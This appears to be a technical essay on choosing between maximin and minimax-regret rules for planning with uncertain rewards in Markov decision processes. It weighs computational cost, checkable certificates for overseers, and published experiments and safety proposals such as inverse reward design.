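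An agent could consider only rules that weight bad outcomes at least as heavily as good ones, because these are easier to compute. This gives up little, since a cautious agent would want that weighting anyway. It doesn't decide between maximin and minimax regret, however, because maximin treats a bad outcome as a low value, while minimax regret treats it as a large shortfall from what the best policy would achieve under the same reward function.

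Other researchers mention ease of computation in passing as a reason to use one rule over another. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that the hardness of the percentile criterion "motivates a search for more tractable" criteria. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) keeps the percentile criterion as the goal and uses maximin as an efficient way to approximate it. Some researchers instead pursue criteria that are hard to compute. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, replace the percentile criterion with one that also counts average performance, prove that it is NP-hard too, and approximate it. Oh and Kim treat the hardness of minimax regret as a reason to look for better algorithms.

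### The case for letting computation decide

Suppose an agent plans by minimax regret and reports a max regret of 3. If its search for the worst reward function was incomplete, the true max regret may be 30, so the reported figure offers no protection. The people who rely on the agent also have no quick way to discover the mistake, because upper bounds on max regret, unlike maximin guarantees, generally have no short certificates.

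When a minimax-regret solver stops early, the agent follows whatever rule the solver's shortcuts produce instead of minimax regret, and nobody deliberately chose that rule.

This is a good argument for certificates, but a weaker one for the maximin policy. Every policy has a certificate for its worst-case value, so an overseer can demand a certified minimum t and leave the rest of the choice open. For example, the planner could maximise the value under a central reward function c:

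maximise c·f over f and y, subject to

- the flow equations, f ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0
- Cᵀy = −f and −d·y ≥ t.

This is still an LP. In the safe/risky problem, with c at x = 5 and t = 0.5, the agent takes the risky action half the time, which is worth 3 if x = 5 and at least 0.5 whatever x is. Chen and Bowling describe an earlier proposal by Xu and Mannor that also trades performance under a nominal model against worst-case performance.

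If t is the highest value that any policy can guarantee, the LP chooses only among maximin policies. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for uncertain transitions. It calls a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every candidate and better under some, and it shows how to find a best-effort maximin policy with little extra computation. With uncertain rewards, the LP above also finds one, provided that c lies inside R and not on its border. This matters when R contains the all-zero reward function and no function with negative rewards, because every policy is then a maximin policy and the LP picks one that is optimal for c.

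### The case for choosing the rule first

Maximin guarantees a minimum value, which makes sense only if the rewards have a meaningful zero point. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that moving the zero point can change what a worst-case planner chooses.

Adding a different constant to each candidate reward function can change the maximin policy but not the minimax-regret policy. Every policy gains the same amount under a given reward function, so regrets stay the same, but worst-case values can change. In the safe/risky problem, subtracting x from both rewards gives the safe action a reward of 1 − x and the risky action a reward of 0. The safe action is still better exactly when x is below 1. A policy that takes the risky action with probability p now has value (1 − p)(1 − x), which has a minimum of −9(1 − p) at x = 10. The maximin policy therefore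 always takes the risky action, whereas before it always took the safe one. The minimax-regret policy still takes the risky action with probability 0.9.

Demonstrations and comparisons between policies cannot determine these constants, because no constant changes which policy is better. If R comes from such evidence, the maximin choice depends on a convention for setting them. This objection does not apply if the rewards measure something with a natural zero, such as money or lives saved.

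Engelen and colleagues give a related reason for preferring regret. A policy's worst-case value may be low because the policy is poor, or only because one candidate environment is hard for every policy, and maximin does not distinguish these cases.

An agent that chose its rule by ease of computation could become more or less cautious just because somebody wrote the same set of reward functions in a different form. Both rules are easy to compute if R is given as a list of reward functions, but only maximin is easy if R is given as inequalities.

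The hardness result is also about worst cases, and real problems may be much easier. The best recent evidence comes from KAPS, the exact search for finite lists of MDPs in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. On a laptop with a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, while an older MIP method did so on 3.

### The 2009 comparison of policy quality

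Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules by simulating users who had hidden reward functions and answered bound queries about single rewards. After each answer, they computed a maximin policy and a minimax-regret policy and measured each policy's true regret, which is its loss relative to the best policy for the hidden reward function. The main tests used 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions.

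Maximin policies took much less time to compute, but minimax-regret policies had far lower true regret. With the better of two methods for choosing questions, minimax regret gave a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, or less than one per unknown reward, and one proven optimal after fewer than 100 on average.

The choice of questions accounts for part of this advantage. One method always asked about the reward with the widest interval. The other, the current-solution method, also took into account how often the current policy or its strongest rival visited each state-action pair, so the rule in use influenced the questions. With this method, the minimax-regret policies soon had higher worst-case values than the maximin policies. This was possible only because the rules were applied to different R, since a maximin policy by definition has the highest worst-case value for a given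 R. The regret-based questions had narrowed R in more useful places. They eliminated regret faster than the widest-interval method, even though they left the intervals at 67.8% of their original total length and the widest-interval method cut them to 15.6%.

The widest-interval questions allow a cleaner test because they do not depend on the rule. Both rules are applied to the same R after each answer, so any difference in true regret comes from the rule itself. Regan and Boutilier report that minimax-regret policies won "by a wide margin" in general, but they give no separate figure for this comparison.

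The experiment also left out a simple alternative, planning for the midpoint of every reward interval. This requires solving only one ordinary MDP, and its max regret is at most twice the lowest possible. It might have done about as well as minimax regret. Because the intervals were independent, the maximin policy planned for the lower end of every interval, where the true reward seldom lies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that maximin performs poorly on such problems, but weaker evidence that the extra computation for minimax regret was necessary.

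In the 90-state server-allocation problem, where each relaxed regret computation took under 3 seconds, the regret-based questions covered about 12% of the state-action pairs, compared with 68% for the maximin-based ones. Each rule again influenced which questions were asked in its own run. Regan and Boutilier argue that reducing the number of questions matters more than reducing computation, as long as the wait between questions is reasonable. Three seconds is probably reasonable for someone who has to think about each answer.

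### Changing the rule

A planner could instead use a rule that is easier to compute or explain than maximin or minimax regret. The simplest alternative is regret against a fixed reference policy, which can be minimized with a linear program when only the rewards are uncertain. Petrik and colleagues motivate it with a company or hospital that already has a strategy, and whose managers will not usually deploy an untested policy without assurance that it will do no worse. When the transitions are known, that assurance has a short certificate. However, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is bad.

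If the planner has probabilities for the rewards, the percentile criterion is another option. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) reports that some forms of it are efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". One of the solvable forms has normally distributed rewards. If their mean is μ and their covariance matrix is Σ, the agent gets at least

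μ·f − 1.645 · √(fᵀΣf)

with 95% probability, and a planner can maximise this expression efficiently. It is also the worst-case value of f over an ellipsoid of reward functions centred on μ, so the percentile criterion here is maximin over a particular set. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach offers no bound on performance. In this example, nothing limits how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be.

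Xu and Mannor propose a third alternative alongside their hardness result. It minimises a weighted sum of the mean and the variance of the regret, and they prove that a planner can compute the resulting policy. A short calculation shows why this is easier than minimax regret. If r̄ is the mean reward function and k lists the covariances of V*(r) with each reward, then

mean regret = E[V*(r)] − r̄·f

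variance of regret = Var[V*(r)] − 2k·f + fᵀΣf.

The rival's policy enters the formula only through V*(r), which does not depend on f. The planner can estimate k by sampling reward functions and solving an ordinary MDP for each, then minimise a convex quadratic function over F. The planner does not have to find the worst reward function, because the formula contains only averages.

Variance is a crude measure of risk, however, because it penalises unusually small regrets as well as large ones. Suppose one policy always has a regret of 5, and another has a regret of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The second is better in every case, but its mean of 2 and variance of 4 add up to 6, while the first policy's mean of 5 and variance of 0 add up to 5. If the rule weights mean and variance equally, it selects the first policy.

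The average of the worst regrets avoids this. Draw K reward functions r₁, …, r_K, compute their best values, and minimise the average of the largest 10% of the regrets:

minimise t + (1/(0.1K)) · Σ uᵢ over f in F, t and u, subject to uᵢ ≥ V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f − t and uᵢ ≥ 0 for each i.

This LP applies conditional value at risk to regret instead of value. The next table shows the policy each alternative selects in the safe/risky problem if x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

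| Rule | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 |
| Percentile criterion, 95% | 0 |
| Percentile criterion, 80% | 1 |
| Average value over the worst 10% of cases | 0 |
| Average value over the worst 50% of cases | 1 |
| Mean plus variance of regret, equal weights | 1 |
| Variance of regret alone | 0.972 |
| Average regret over the worst 10% of cases | 0.994 |

The rules based on value switch between the two actions when the planner changes the setting, while those based on regret nearly always take the risky action, which is better in 90% of cases. All of these rules need probabilities, so a planner that has only inequalities would have to make the probabilities up.

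### Which rules safety proposals have used

In *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot treats its designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. If the designer never considered lava, the written function is little evidence of how bad lava is, so many reward functions could be the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample some of them and plan for the worst case, which they call "a simple approach". They reject maximizing expected value because it is the same as planning for the mean reward function, which ignores the uncertainty.

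*Inverse Reward Design* mentions a linear programming method for the version in which one reward function applies to the whole route, but it uses a version that takes the worst reward function separately at each step. It does not give ease of computation as a reason for this choice. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in a pilot test, and the paper suggests this is because its samples were only approximate. The step-by-step version needs only one sample that makes lava look bad and another that makes a second hazard look bad, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that does both.

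Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner is also closer to regret than its "worst case" label suggests. Because of the zero-point problem, they measure each reward relative to a baseline, and they tested three. The baseline that worked best was the average behaviour of a robot that follows the designer's reward function in the training environment. If the planner did not take the minimum separately at each step, this would be regret against a fixed reference. With another baseline, a smoothed version of the best achievable reward, the rule approximates minimax regret over the samples. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation, and they concede that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

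*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, subtracts the variance of the reward from its expected value, because this did best among the methods tested. While the robot was still unsure of the reward function, it took very safe routes that earned much less.

Among other safety researchers, Huang and colleagues used maximin to learn from an expert, but judged their own polynomial-time method too slow to be practical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose minimax regret for training because maximising the average return can allow goal misgeneralisation. The relative ease of computing maximin does not appear to have been the main reason in any of these cases.

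When the transitions are uncertain, ease of computation has more influence, but on the choice of model rather than the choice of rule. Abate and colleagues explain that researchers commonly assume independence between states or actions to make maximin tractable. Maximin is NP-hard without some such assumption. A planner could likewise keep minimax regret and simplify the uncertainty, for example by describing the uncertain rewards with a few unknown weights.

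### Problem size and structure

The number of states alone is a poor guide to when minimax regret becomes too hard to compute. These are some of the KAPS results with a 300-second limit. The gap is the most by which the regret of the best policy found could exceed the lowest possible regret, as a share of that policy's regret.

| Problem | States | MDPs on the list | KAPS | Older MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
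| Maintenance | 501 | 18 | Optimal in 9 s | 97.8% gap |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | Optimal in 197 s | No bound |
| Disaster rescue | 100 | 20 | 14.2% gap | No bound |
| Frozen lake, 5 × 5 | 25 | 5 | Optimal in 91 s | Optimal in 202 s |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 5 | 20.2% gap | 22.6% gap |

These tests use short lists of MDPs, where evaluating a policy's regret is easy. Evaluating it is hard with a reward polytope, so the tests probably make the exact approach look more practical than it would be there. But if a few unknown weights determine all the rewards, the planner can list the corners of R and compute minimax regret exactly, and maximin has little computational advantage.

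Maximin also loses its computational advantage in very large problems. An agent whose policy is a neural network cannot solve an LP over all its states, and training for the worst case produces no certificate. In the maze experiments, maximin training did not produce capable agents. The computational argument for maximin therefore applies mainly to mid-sized problems that have many separate unknown rewards and an explicit model that fits in an LP.

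### Whether the approximation errs on the safe side

Much depends on which way an approximation can be wrong. Petrik and colleagues give an example with uncertain transitions. Their approximate algorithm assumes that the model is exactly right wherever the current policy goes, and if that is false, the new policy can turn out worse than the current one. The standard alternative compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the current one, and keeps the current policy unless the new one's estimate is higher. That is safe, but it can miss arbitrarily large improvements. In their experiments, the approximate algorithm did significantly better, despite lacking a safety guarantee.

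When the possible reward functions form a polytope, an incomplete search for the one that maximizes a policy's regret can underestimate that regret. The linear programming (LP) relaxation of the mixed-integer program for maximum regret gives an upper bound instead, and LP duality provides a short certificate for it. A planner can therefore follow minimax regret approximately and still give others a guarantee they can check, although the bound may be too loose to be useful.

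### Who checks, and with how much computing power

If the people who run the planner trust their solver, the hardness of minimax regret only means a longer computation, and they can decide whether a better policy is worth the wait. A regulator or human overseer who has less computing power than the planner, and some reason to doubt it, needs a claim they can check without repeating the search. They can check a guaranteed minimum value, a guarantee of doing no worse than the current policy, or an upper bound on regret from a relaxed MIP, but generally not an exact max regret.

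Faster computers and better algorithms help the planner more than the overseer. On the same laptop, KAPS finished the larger maintenance problem in 9 seconds, while the older MIP had barely narrowed its bounds after 300. Such progress weakens the argument that nobody can compute minimax regret. But an overseer checking a minimax-regret policy may have to repeat a search that grows with the planner's problems, while the work of checking a maximin certificate grows only in proportion to the size of the LP.
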